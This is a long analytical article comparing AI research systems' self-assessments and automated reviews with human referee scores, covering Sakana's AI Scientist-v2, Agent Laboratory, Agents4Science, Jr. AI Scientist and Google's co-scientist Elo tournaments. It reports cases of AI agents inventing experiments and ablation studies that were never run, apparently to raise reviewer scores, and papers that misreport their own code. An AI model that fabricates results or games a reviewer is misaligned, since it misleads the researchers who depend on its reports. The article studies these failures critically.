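Yamada and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with many weaker ones. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write a paper that passes review, but it doesn't show how often the system does so, because no referee saw the other 34 write-ups. The filtering also relied on human judgement, since someone had to read the code to check whether it matched the idea.

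The two accounts of the filtering differ in emphasis. The 2026 paper lists topic, working code and formatting as the criteria, which makes the filtering sound like quality control. In the 2025 announcement, Sakana AI says the team submitted "those we thought were the top 3", considering both quality and diversity. Picking the best papers raises the expected score more than removing broken ones does, so it is safer to assume the three were better than the system's typical output.

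The last filter also missed faults that the developers say they screened for. Both rejected papers had question marks where citations should have been, and the label-noise paper repeated figures from its main text in its appendix.

The Automated Reviewer does not appear in any account of the selection, so it was a held-out reviewer for these papers, and nobody raised its scores by picking the papers it rated highest. The result may not carry over to systems that use their internal reviewer to choose what to submit.

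### The workshop's scores

The compositional regularisation paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. On the workshop's scale, a 6 is marginally above the acceptance threshold and a 7 is a good paper that should be accepted. The average put the paper in the top 45 per cent, or about nineteenth of 43 submissions. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so the paper was well within the range that is normally accepted.

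The other two papers scored below the acceptance threshold. Their scores appear in the reviews that Yamada and colleagues reprint, but not in the summary list of the three submissions. Two referees each gave the label-noise paper a 3, a clear rejection. The pest paper received scores of 3, 7 and 4, an average of 4.67.

Strictly speaking, the workshop never accepted the first paper. The developers withdrew it after the reviews, so the organisers did not carry out a meta-review, the step in which they weigh the referees' reports and make the decision. The published accounts treat this gap differently:

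- In the 2025 announcement, Sakana AI acknowledges that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper.
- In their technical report on the system, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) write that the paper would have passed the meta-review if a human had written it.
- The 2026 article reports that the organisers thought acceptance likely "in all likelihood", while the supplement's summary list simply marks the paper as accepted.

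The paper is most accurately described as scoring above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, because scores and acceptance decisions can differ. Sakana AI mentions another company's partly machine-written papers in ICLR's Tiny Papers track. Reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the organisers accepted the papers because the track aims to be inclusive. That account comes from a competitor, but it shows why readers can learn little from "accepted at ICLR" without the scores.

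The individual reviews suggest that chance played a part. One referee gave the pest paper a 7, equal to the highest score the successful paper received, while another called it a clear rejection. If the other referees had scored it as the first did, two of the three papers would have passed. The developers published only two of the successful paper's three reviews. The referee who gave it a 6 reported a confidence of 2, which on that form means the referee quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. Much of that short review is praise for how well the paper fits the workshop's theme.

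One success in three attempts shows that a paper from this system can pass review at a workshop, but it gives almost no information about the pass rate. If every paper that the developers selected had the same chance of passing, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 1 to 91 per cent. The result also does not show that the selected papers were worse than typical human submissions, because three papers that each had a 70 per cent chance of acceptance would produce one success or none about 22 per cent of the time.

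### Four judgements of the same papers

The developers reviewed each paper twice, by workshop standards and by main conference standards. The Automated Reviewer did the same, using its default prompt for the conference and a version the developers had adapted for a workshop. The table shows these judgements beside those of the workshop's referees.

| Judge | Standard | Compositional regularisation | Label noise | Pest detection |
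|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop referees | Workshop | 6, 7, 6 (above the bar) | 3, 3 (below) | 3, 7, 4 (below) |
| Developers | Workshop | 5, borderline accept | 3, reject | 3, reject |
| Developers | Main conference | 4, borderline reject | 2, strong reject | 2, strong reject |
| Automated Reviewer, conference prompt | Main conference | below the bar | below | below |
| Automated Reviewer, workshop prompt | Workshop | above the bar | below | below |

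The judges who applied the workshop's standard all passed the same paper and failed the other two, while those who applied the conference standard failed all three. The developers had the most reason to be generous, but they gave the paper that passed the workshop's standard a 5, while the workshop's referees gave it an average of 6.33. However, the labels for these scores, "borderline accept" and "marginally above acceptance threshold," mean nearly the same thing.

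These judgements are not fully independent. The developers' reviews are undated, so the team may have known the workshop's scores when it wrote them. Their verdicts also seem to have shifted, since Sakana AI's 2025 announcement says that the papers it sent "may qualify" for the workshop track, without singling one out, whereas the 2026 article states that one of the three met that standard. The developers also gave the two rejected papers identical scores in every category, with almost word-for-word the same explanations. The explanation for the pest paper says that it downplays earlier research, a criticism that fits the label-noise paper better. At least part of one review was probably copied from the other, so the two rejections should count for less than two separate opinions.

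The Automated Reviewer's scores were not inflated here. With its default prompt, it rejected a paper that the workshop's referees liked, although it was applying a higher standard than they were. The only people who judged the papers by that higher standard were the developers, and they agreed with the Automated Reviewer on all three.

Based on its false positive rates on past ICLR papers, the Automated Reviewer would be expected to accept one or two of these three papers, and to reject all three only 11 to 17 per cent of the time. The agreement may have been due to chance, but more likely these papers were easier to reject than the typical ICLR rejection, which is often close to the acceptance threshold.

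The reviewer also gave low scores to other machine-written papers. Yamada and colleagues ran it on papers from the version of the system that starts from human-written code, covering four underlying models and three research topics. Average scores ranged from 1.11 to 3.4 out of 10, and no paper scored above 5. No outside referee scored these papers, so the low scores could be accurate, too low or too high.

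The size of the score gap for the three workshop papers is also unknown, because the developers report only whether the Automated Reviewer put each paper above or below the acceptance threshold. A score of 5 for the successful paper under the workshop prompt would look the same in the table as a 9, although a 9 would have been far too generous. The evidence therefore supports agreement on the verdicts but cannot be used to calibrate the scores.

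### When the developers adapted the reviewer

The workshop prompt's perfect record would be more impressive if the developers had fixed the prompt before they knew the referees' scores. Yamada and colleagues do not say when they wrote it, but the dates suggest that they already knew the scores. The result was public by 7 April 2025, when Sakana AI added the technical report to its announcement. OpenAI released o4-mini, the model that runs the Automated Reviewer, on 16 April. If the developers used the o4-mini version for these tests, as the 2026 paper implies, they ran both prompts after the result was public. They could have tried an earlier reviewer on another model first, so the dates do not prove that they knew the scores when they wrote the prompt.

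The order matters because a developer who knows the answer can adjust a prompt until the reviewer gives that answer, even without meaning to. Tests on past ICLR papers showed that small changes in wording have large effects on this reviewer. Yamada and colleagues say that the prompt and threshold must be changed when a reviewer moves from conference to workshop papers. They print the conference prompt but not the workshop one, so outsiders cannot tell how much they changed the prompt.

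With only three papers, a match is also easy to get. A reviewer that scored at random would rank the successful paper first one time in three. A developer who was free to move the threshold after seeing the result could then place it between that paper and the other two, reproducing the workshop's verdicts exactly. The match is therefore at most weak evidence that the reviewer ranked the papers correctly, and no evidence that the workshop threshold is in the right place. The rejections under the conference prompt are more informative, because the developers did not adapt that prompt to these papers.

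The developers' claim that recent versions of the system approach borderline quality for workshops relies on a conversion from conference scores. They treat a conference score of 4, a borderline reject, as roughly borderline for a workshop, and acknowledge that no exact conversion exists. They gave the successful paper 4 for a conference and 5 for a workshop, which is consistent with the conversion, but the same team produced both the marks and the conversion. Running the workshop prompt on the other 40 submissions, with the organisers' and authors' consent, would have been a much better test.

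### What the code check found

The developers also read the code behind the three papers and reran parts of it. In the successful paper, they found several problems that the workshop's referees had not raised. The most serious one concerns the test data.

The paper is about whether a network can solve expressions that were not in its training data, and it describes its 200 test expressions as "not seen during training". The system had generated the training and test sets with the same random procedure and never removed duplicates. To measure the overlap, the developers ran this procedure ten times with the digits 1 to 9, addition and multiplication, generating 1,000 training expressions and 200 test expressions each time. Yamada and colleagues report that, on average, about 57 per cent of the test set overlapped with the training set.

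The true overlap was probably much higher. Each expression is two digits joined by an operator, such as 3+4. With 81 possible pairs of digits and two operators, there are only 162 possible expressions. The chance that a particular expression never appears in 1,000 random draws is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.002, so about 99.8 per cent of the expressions in the test set should also appear in the training set.

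The figure of 57 per cent appears if one counts each distinct test expression only once but still divides by 200. In 200 random draws from 162 possible expressions, about 115 are distinct, and 115/200 is 57.5 per cent. Yamada and colleagues do not explain how they counted, but this matches their figure closely. Using all four basic operators would give 324 possible expressions, and about 95 per cent of the test set would still be in the training data.

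The network's accuracy of about 84 per cent on the test set was mostly accuracy on expressions from its training data. The experiment therefore could not measure the penalty's effect on new expressions, which the paper claims to study. The paper's conclusion that the penalty is useless for them may still be correct.

Neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap. The referees had only the paper, which said there was none, although the small number of possible expressions might have made a careful reader suspicious. The Automated Reviewer also reads only a paper's text, so it had no better chance of finding the overlap. The developers' score may not reflect the problem either, because their review omits it from the paper's weaknesses and they describe it only in a separate section on the code.

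A second problem is that the code doesn't match the method described in the paper. According to the paper, the penalty discourages sudden changes in the network's hidden state, its running memory of the expression so far. The code instead applies the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input symbol before the network processes it. The referee who gave the paper a 7, its highest score, found the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state interesting and praised the experiments for showing why it failed, although the system had never tested that idea.

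The paper also misreports one of its results. In an appendix, it states that adding attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, made little difference to accuracy, but the accompanying figure shows the network with attention reaching 100 per cent, well above the basic version. When the developers reran the experiment, the network scored 100 per cent with attention and 85 per cent without it. These scores fell to 56 per cent and zero when the developers replaced the numbers 1 to 9 with 10 to 19, so the perfect score had depended on how easy the task was. The same referee asked whether attention might help, apparently without noticing the experiment in the appendix.

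The code check of the two rejected papers found similar mismatches. The label-noise paper reports that temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting a model's confidence, brought only limited improvement, but the system had written code for temperature scaling and never run it. The code's main measure of confidence error was correct, which the developers confirmed by comparing it with a standard software library.

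The pest paper describes a study of training on several datasets at once, but the system trained a separate model on each. It had tried combined training in an earlier version of the code, which failed to run, and then kept a simpler version that worked. The paper also gives the size of the full crop dataset, 25,126 images, although the experiments used about 2,500 because the developers had reduced the dataset.

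The referees could see some of these faults in the rejected papers. One noticed that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, and two complained about the label-noise paper's missing references and hard-to-read figures. One of the pest paper's referees could not work out what its multi-dataset training meant, but the referee who gave the paper a 7 recommended this training as a way to improve models. The successful paper had fewer visible faults, and its most serious fault could be confirmed only by looking at the code.

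## How far internal and human scores differ on the same papers

For the three workshop papers, we can compare verdicts but not scores. A few other teams have had both a language model and an outside judge assess the same machine-written papers. At one extreme, the model scored papers more than two points higher than people did on a ten-point scale. At the other, the model rejected nearly every paper, including papers that people had accepted.

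### Agent Laboratory: 2.3 points too high

Agent Laboratory, a system from the chipmaker AMD and Johns Hopkins University, takes a research idea from a person, searches the literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes a report. In *Agent Laboratory*, Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) had it write 15 papers without further human help, using each of three OpenAI models to answer five research questions. One question was whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests.

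The automated reviewer used the NeurIPS form and was adapted from the one that Lu and colleagues built for The AI Scientist in 2024. Ten volunteer PhD students each read and scored three randomly assigned papers on the same criteria, so each paper had about two human ratings.

| Criterion | Automated reviewer | PhD students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 3.1 | 2.0 | +1.1 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2.9 | 2.3 | +0.6 |
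| Clarity (1–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | +1.2 |
| Soundness (1–4) | 2.9 | 1.9 | +1.0 |
| Presentation (1–4) | 3.2 | 2.5 | +0.7 |
| Contribution (1–4) | 2.9 | 2.1 | +0.8 |
| Overall (1–10) | 6.1 | 3.8 | +2.3 |

On the NeurIPS scale, the automated average is a weak accept and the students' average is just under a borderline reject. Accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024 averaged 5.85. A developer who saw only the automated scores would conclude that the typical Agent Laboratory paper was slightly better than the typical accepted paper, but the students scored it about two points below the accepted average.

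The largest gap was in clarity, at 1.2 points on a scale that spans three points. Missing code and data can't explain it, because a reader can judge clarity without them. Figures might explain part of it, because the original AI Scientist reviewer read only text, and Schmidgall and colleagues admit that their system's figures were worse than The AI Scientist's. They also found their system's reports less satisfying overall, although the automated reviewer scored them higher.

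Schmidgall and colleagues also conclude that human scores do not predict the automated ones. The evidence that they give beside this claim is the average difference of 2.3 points, which shows severity and not discrimination. Their averages for each model do give some support to the claim:

| Model that wrote the papers | Automated reviewer | PhD students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 3.5 | +2.7 |
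| o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.8 | +2.2 |
| o1-preview | 5.9 | 4.0 | +1.9 |

The automated reviewer ranked the three models in the opposite order to the students. However, its averages differ by only 0.3 points, and each covers five papers, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. The gap between the automated and student scores is less likely to be due to chance, since it is close to two points or more for all three models.

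Two features of the study may have lowered the human scores. The students presumably knew that a machine had written the reports, because they also rated how useful an AI tool would be if it could generate the report by itself. Agent Laboratory's reports are meant to inform a researcher who then writes the real paper, so they weren't written to meet the standard of the NeurIPS form. However, the automated reviewer used the same form and still passed them.

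A quoted "human rating" should include the question the raters answered. For the same 15 reports, students rated the tool's usefulness between 4.0 and 4.4 on a five-point scale, but the quality of the experiments between 2.6 and 3.2.

In a second experiment, researchers who had guided the system at each stage gave the resulting papers an average of 4.13 out of 10, slightly below the 4.38 that outside researchers gave the same papers. The steps between possible averages suggest only about four participants, so this difference means little, but the scores from the researchers involved show no sign of the 2.3-point inflation in the automated scores.

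Agent Laboratory used an automated reviewer's scores while editing each draft. Three reviewer agents then scored the finished report so that another agent could decide whether to revise it. Schmidgall and colleagues had reason to trust the reviewer's design, because Lu and colleagues had found it about as accurate as human reviewers on 500 ICLR papers. The design was less accurate on machine-written papers that the system had revised using the reviewer's scores.

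### The AI Scientist's own reviewer: harsh and poorly informed

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart ran the 2024 version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o as its language model. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. It completed seven papers, and its built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all of them.

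The system's reviewer rejected the papers, and Beel and colleagues thought that reputable conferences and journals would probably do the same. But the reviewer rejected them for the wrong reasons. It often criticised the use of a single small dataset of film ratings, which was fair, but that limitation came from how the researchers had set up the experiment. It did not catch repeated text, missing sections or flawed results, and Beel and colleagues say it found none of the truly serious problems.

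Beel and colleagues then gave the reviewer ten papers written by people, five that conferences had accepted and five that they had rejected. The reviewer rejected nine. Beel and colleagues say that conferences had accepted four of those nine and had rejected the one paper the reviewer recommended. These statements contradict each other, because if the reviewer recommended only a paper that conferences had rejected, it must have turned down all five accepted papers.

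Either way, the reviewer was harsh, so its seven rejections are less informative. A reviewer that rejects nine papers in ten regardless of quality would reject seven in a row about 48 per cent of the time. The result also fits earlier tests on ICLR papers, where GPT-4o, in its own verdicts, rejected most of the papers that people had accepted.

Ten papers are too few to show that the AI reviewer was harsher than a second human committee would have been. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, the second committee rejected about 52 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted. At that rate, a human committee would reject at least four out of five accepted papers about one time in five, and all five about one time in 26. Beel and colleagues also question whether human decisions are the right benchmark, since an AI reviewer that disagrees with people may still have found real weaknesses.

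Beel and colleagues' results look like the opposite of Agent Laboratory's, although both reviewers are based on the same design. Part of the contrast may arise because Beel and colleagues counted verdicts, while Schmidgall and colleagues averaged scores. Lu and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o's verdicts were much stricter than its scores, so the reviewer that rejected all seven papers might have given some of them respectable scores.

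### Agents4Science: people read only the papers that the models liked

At Agents4Science, human experts read only the 79 of 253 papers whose scores from the three AI reviewers averaged 4.0 or more. The two sets of figures on how well these judges agreed cover different papers.

Across all the Agents4Science submissions, scores from pairs of models correlated at 0.48 on average, far above the correlation of about 0.14 to 0.18 between two human referees of the same ICLR 2026 paper. These submissions may have varied more in quality than the ICLR papers, which would raise the correlation. The figure also measures only agreement between models, which could come from shared blind spots.

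The figures for agreement with people cover only the 79 selected papers:

| AI reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Mean absolute difference from the expert, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Bianchi and colleagues consider the first two models the most aligned with the experts, but how the conference chose the 79 papers distorts the comparison. A paper could reach 4.0 because it was good or because at least one model overrated it, and no human reviewed the papers that the models underrated. The selection therefore favored papers that the models overrated.

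An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the models and the experts would give the same average score over all 253 papers, with the same spread, so there is no inflation overall. Suppose also that their scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. The 31 per cent of papers that the models scored highest would average 1.13 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), but the experts would place those papers only 0.57 above it. Comparing scores on the selected papers alone would show a gap of more than half a standard deviation, created entirely by the selection.

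For the same reason, GPT-5's low average might reflect excessive severity or a fair view of weak submissions.

The mean absolute difference also doesn't show which score was higher, but for Gemini it was fairly clearly the model's. The highest possible score is 6, so if Gemini scored nearly all of these papers at least as high as the expert did, an average difference of 2.73 means the experts averaged no more than 3.27, close to a borderline reject. Papers were selected only if the three models' scores averaged at least 4.0, so the models' combined average would be at least 0.7 points above the experts'. Part of that gap comes from selection and part from Gemini's tendency to score high, and the published averages don't separate the two.

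Gemini, for example, called a paper on making machine-written text more human "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human expert found that the paper did not show a complete analysis of its three datasets, and suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable results.

Only one expert read each paper, so nobody knows how far two experts would have differed, and 0.91 might be close to the normal disagreement between people. The public list of Agents4Science submissions has columns for the AI reviewers' scores and for the human review, so an outsider could work out which score was higher for each paper that the experts read.

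### Jr. AI Scientist: a better score and experiments that never happened

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system from the University of Tokyo that starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, and writes up the result. The system used reviewers based on GPT-4o to revise its drafts. The team graded the finished papers with DeepReviewer, a language model that other researchers had trained on example reviews and that was not used in the revisions. The team also ran DeepReviewer, which scores papers from 1 to 10, on public papers from five other systems.

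| System | Papers | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jr. AI Scientist | 3 | 5.75 | 5.00 | 6.25 |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.92 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 10 | 3.30 | 2.00 | 4.25 |
| AI-Researcher | 7 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 4.25 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 3.25 |

The three Jr. AI Scientist papers were selected from 18. The system wrote six papers for each of three starting points, and one of the authors picked the best of each six after checking the text, results and code. All 18 averaged 5.30, so the selection raised the average score by about half a point. Developers usually publish their better papers, so the other systems' papers may have been selected in a similar way.

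The person and DeepReviewer tended to prefer the same papers, but not always. In one group of six, DeepReviewer gave the paper the person chose a 6 and two others 6.25 and 6.50. Miyai and colleagues found more invented numbers and unsupported claims in those two than in the chosen paper.

Miyai and colleagues then compared the three chosen papers line by line with the code and results. The papers cited no non-existent works, and the methods did not leak test data. But two of the three, with scores of 5 and 6, described additional experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions explicitly forbade this. The invented experiments were in the secondary analyses, not the main results, and the researchers warn that a human referee could easily miss them too.

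During development, the team also saw the writing agent make up ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. The agent often did this when an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few of them, and the review score improved.

For outside review, Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, which rejected them. The reviews, written by the conference's three language models, criticised small improvements over the starting method, limited novelty, a lack of comparisons with other methods and weak theory, but praised the comprehensive ablation studies. No human scored any of the 18 papers, so the study cannot show how far internal and human scores differ.

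The table may allow one comparison with human scores, because Miyai and colleagues used DeepReviewer to score three public papers by The AI Scientist-v2, the same number that its developers sent to the ICLR workshop. If these are the same papers, DeepReviewer's average score for them was 2.75, about 1.9 points below the workshop referees' average of 4.67. DeepReviewer gave none of them more than 3.25, while *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2* reports that the referees gave the best one an average of 6.33. Part of the gap comes from the workshop's lower bar, but the developers gave the best paper a 4 by conference standards, which is still higher than DeepReviewer's score.

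### Zochi and Carl: acceptances without matching scores

Zochi, from the company Intology, has the strongest human verdict of any system in the table. According to Intology's announcement, reposted as *zochi publishes a paper*, one of its papers was accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. DeepReviewer gave two Zochi papers an average score of 4.50, which would be a borderline reject on the NeurIPS form. If the ACL paper was one of the two, an outside AI reviewer was again harsher than people, but Miyai and colleagues do not name the papers in their table. Even then, the size of the gap couldn't be calculated, because an acceptance is not a numerical score.

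Human referees accepted three of four papers by Carl, the Autoscience Institute's AI system, in double-blind review without knowing that an AI system had written them, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. The papers had varying amounts of human input. Buntz (2025) reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* that they went to workshops at ICLR 2025. Intology puts the acceptance rate of such workshops at about 60 to 70 per cent, so two or three of four ordinary papers would be expected to get in. Carl's papers could pass review, but without an internal score to compare, we can't tell whether Carl overrates its own work.

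CycleResearcher has a DeepReviewer score and no human one to set beside it.

### Five papers with AI judges on both sides

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) used much newer models. A coding agent running on an OpenAI model chose its own questions and wrote five papers, mostly on environmental topics such as whether satellite data can detect yearly changes in tree cover. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each first draft. Claude had the agent's code and records, and it reran each study before scoring the draft from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The agent then revised the paper.

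Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another model, Muse Wonder, each reviewed the final versions twice. They could search the web but saw only the papers. These were the only outside judges, so the study has no human scores. Fujimura says a human evaluation is planned and describes the outside scores as uncalibrated.

| Criterion (1–5) | Claude Opus 5.5, drafts with records | Gemini 4 Argon, final papers | Muse Wonder, final papers |
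|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Verifiability | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Novelty | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Usefulness | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Clarity | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Verifiability is the only criterion on which the internal reviewer, Claude, scored the work higher than both outside models, by 0.7 and 2.2 points. This is not good evidence of inflation, because Claude had regenerated the papers' numbers from the records and could base a 5 for verifiability on that test. Gemini and Muse Wonder could only guess from the text whether someone else could regenerate the numbers.

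On correctness, the internal reviewer was the harshest of the three. It found real problems, such as a draft that presented a positive result even though the planned control tests had produced equally large changes. The agent fully or partly accepted all 40 of its findings, so the outside models were probably judging better papers. The drafts, evidence and models all differed, so none of the gaps in the table can be attributed to a single cause.

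The two outside models also gave different scores. On a ten-point conference scale, which Claude did not use, Gemini averaged 5.4 and Muse Wonder 4.1. When the same model reviewed the same paper twice, its scores differed by only about half a point on average. Choosing a different outside model could therefore change the measured gap by more than a point, even with the same internal reviewer and papers.

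### The range of the gaps

The results use different scales and kinds of judge, so the table groups them by scale. A positive gap means the automated reviewer scored the work higher.

| Scale | Papers | Automated reviewer | Outside judge | Gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 15 by Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall and colleagues) | Adapted AI Scientist reviewer, in-loop | 10 PhD students | +2.3 | Students probably knew that a machine wrote the papers |
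| 1–10 | 3 by The AI Scientist-v2 (Miyai and colleagues) | DeepReviewer, held-out | Workshop referees | About −1.9 | Papers probably the same, but judged by different standards |
| 1–6 | 79 at Agents4Science (Bianchi and colleagues) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One expert per paper | 0.91, 1.09 and 2.73, without signs | The AI scores decided which papers people read |
| 1–5 | 5 by a coding agent (Fujimura) | Claude Opus 5.5, with records | Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, both AI | Verifiability +0.7 and +2.2; correctness −0.8 and −0.2 | No human judge; drafts compared with final papers |
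| Accept or reject | 7 by The AI Scientist (Beel and colleagues) | GPT-4o | The researchers' own opinion | None | The reviewer rejected almost everything |
| Accept or reject | 3 workshop papers (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*) | Automated Reviewer, held-out | Workshop referees | None with the workshop prompt | Three papers, and the developers adapted the prompt |

On a ten-point scale, internal scores for machine-written papers range from about two points below human scores to 2.3 points above them. Only the Agent Laboratory study had people and the system's own reviewer give numerical scores to the same complete set of papers. It is therefore the best single piece of evidence that systems inflate their own scores, and it covers 15 papers.

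Similar gaps appear when language models score papers that people wrote. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human referees gave ICLR 2026 submissions an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 averaged 6.8 and the open models Llama and Qwen both averaged 7.9. These gaps of 2.5 to 3.6 points are at least as large as Agent Laboratory's. GPT-5's scores still correlated at 0.62 with each paper's average human score, so it ranked papers moderately well despite being far too lenient.

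LLM reviewers do not always inflate the scores of human-written papers either. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with referees on 300 submissions to the same conference. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic rated rejected papers and ordinary accepted ones much as people did, but rated the papers chosen for talks, usually the strongest, lower than people did. They also used a narrower range of scores. A reviewer that avoids extreme scores will tend to overrate very weak papers and underrate very strong ones, so the average gap between its scores and human scores depends on the quality of the papers.

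In both cases where automated scores were much higher than human scores, the automated scores had influenced the papers or the sample before the comparison. Agent Laboratory used its automated reviewer's scores to guide the writing. Agents4Science used automated scores to select which papers went to the experts, and its widest gap came from Gemini, the most lenient of the three models.

When internal scores matched or fell below human scores, the reviewer had usually played no part in producing the paper. DeepReviewer and the Automated Reviewer were held out, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the drafts before the agent had seen any of its comments. But the ICLR 2026 reviewers had no influence on the papers either, and several were two or three points too generous, so keeping a reviewer out of the process does not guarantee a realistic score. GPT-4o's harsh reviews and Gemini's favorable ones suggest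 that the choice of model matters at least as much, but no study has yet varied reviewer involvement and model choice separately on the same papers with human judges.

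## How self-ranked hypotheses compare with expert ratings and experiments

AI scientist systems also grade their own untested hypotheses, because they can write them far faster than anyone can test them and need some way to choose. At that stage there are no code or results to check, so outsiders can compare a system's grades only with expert opinion or with the results of later experiments.

### Scores a system gives its own ideas

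Lu and colleagues report that, before running any experiments, The AI Scientist scored "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", the idea behind the diffusion paper with the faulty enlarging layer, 9 out of 10 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty.

The finished paper partly supports these scores. Lu and colleagues thought the system had found an interesting and well-motivated direction, which fits the 9. The system completed the experiments, so the 8 for feasibility is defensible. But they disagreed with the paper's explanation of why the method worked. The paper attributed the method's success to its two scales, whereas they thought the network resembled a mixture of experts, a known design that combines the outputs of several smaller networks. That somewhat weakens the 8 for novelty. They suggested that a supervisor might tell the system to refocus the project on mixtures of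 experts, and compared its work to that of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it succeeds.

The internal reviewer gave the finished paper only 5 out of 10, and later papers from the same version of the system averaged lower still. The 9 was for how interesting the idea sounded and the 5 was for the whole paper, so the difference between them doesn't measure inflation. To judge the self-scores, readers need to know whether higher-scoring ideas became better papers, which a single example cannot show. If the model gives nearly every idea an 8 or a 9, its scores barely help in choosing between them.

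Three marks may also contain less information than they seem to. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared pairs of research proposals written by language models and voted on five criteria, including novelty and overall quality. Across the models, the criteria correlated at more than 0.95. Marks for individual ideas probably vary more than averages for whole models, but a 9, an 8 and an 8 could easily all reflect the same favourable impression.

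### How an idea tournament works

A developer can ask a model which of two ideas is better instead of asking it to score each one. *ResearchCube* (2026) cites an earlier study by Baek and colleagues in which a model agreed with people more closely on these comparisons (0.71) than on direct scores (0.64). People agreed with each other more closely still (0.83).

Google's AI co-scientist is the best-known system to rank ideas this way. A team led by Juraj Gottweis and Vivek Natarajan first described it in February 2025, and according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), *Nature* published the latest research on it on 19 May 2026. A scientist states a research goal, and a group of agents, all based on Google's Gemini models, work on it in a loop:

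1. A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature.
2. A reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty.
3. A ranking agent sets pairs of hypotheses against each other, often in a simulated scientific debate, and picks a winner.
4. An evolution agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses, and the new versions go back into the tournament.

The tournament turns wins and losses into Elo ratings, a method best known from chess. Each idea has a rating, R. Before idea A meets idea B, the formula predicts A's chance of winning from the difference between their ratings:

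E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from the prediction:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. K is a constant that limits how far one match can move a rating.

In a hypothetical match, idea A has a rating of 1,200, idea B has 1,300, and K is 32. The formula gives A a 36 per cent chance of winning. If the judge prefers A, A's rating rises by 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, to 1,220, and B's falls to 1,280. If the judge prefers B, the expected winner, only about 12 points move from A to B, and the ratings become 1,188 and 1,312.

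### What a rising Elo rating means

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every idea's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 1,400 is therefore meaningful only relative to other ideas in the same pool. A 1,400 from a leukaemia tournament can't be compared with a 1,400 from a liver disease tournament unless some ideas were entered in both.

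The winner of a match gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating in a pool would stay the same even if every idea became twice as good. The top rating can also rise when no idea has improved. Suppose an idea starts at 1,200 and the judge prefers it to three out of every four opponents, whose ratings stay near 1,200. Its rating will climb to about 1,391, where the formula predicts that win rate. The unchanged idea gains those 191 points by playing more matches.

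A rise in score means more when new ideas compete against old ones and keep winning, because this shows that the judge prefers the later ideas, though the judge may still be wrong. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the co-scientist's tournament as optimisation against an internal language-model judge, and notes that laboratory validation happens outside the system. The tournament improves ideas by the judge's standard, so it also favours features that the judge rates highly for bad reasons.

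A proposal's length can raise its rating. When two models had similar ratings in *Ideation Arena*, human experts preferred the longer proposal in 52.8 to 58.7 per cent of comparisons, depending on the criterion. By the Elo formula, a 58.7 per cent win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 61 points. Longer proposals may deserve some of that advantage, since the experts' overall judgements closely followed how specific a proposal was. But adjusting for length changed the order of the models, and the adjusted rankings correlated with the originals at between 0.75 and 0.88. Language-model judges may have other preferences that nobody has measured.

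Developers can test whether Elo ratings track correctness by including ideas they already know to be true or false and checking whether the correct ones rank highest. These ideas could come from questions with established answers or from a laboratory's unpublished discoveries.

### The bacterial gene-transfer hypothesis

Microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave the co-scientist a test of that kind. They study cf-PICIs, stretches of bacterial DNA that can move between bacteria inside a protein shell. The team took years to work out how the same cf-PICIs get into different species of bacteria. According to the university's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, they chose this question for the test because they had already explored it in the laboratory but had not published the experiments.

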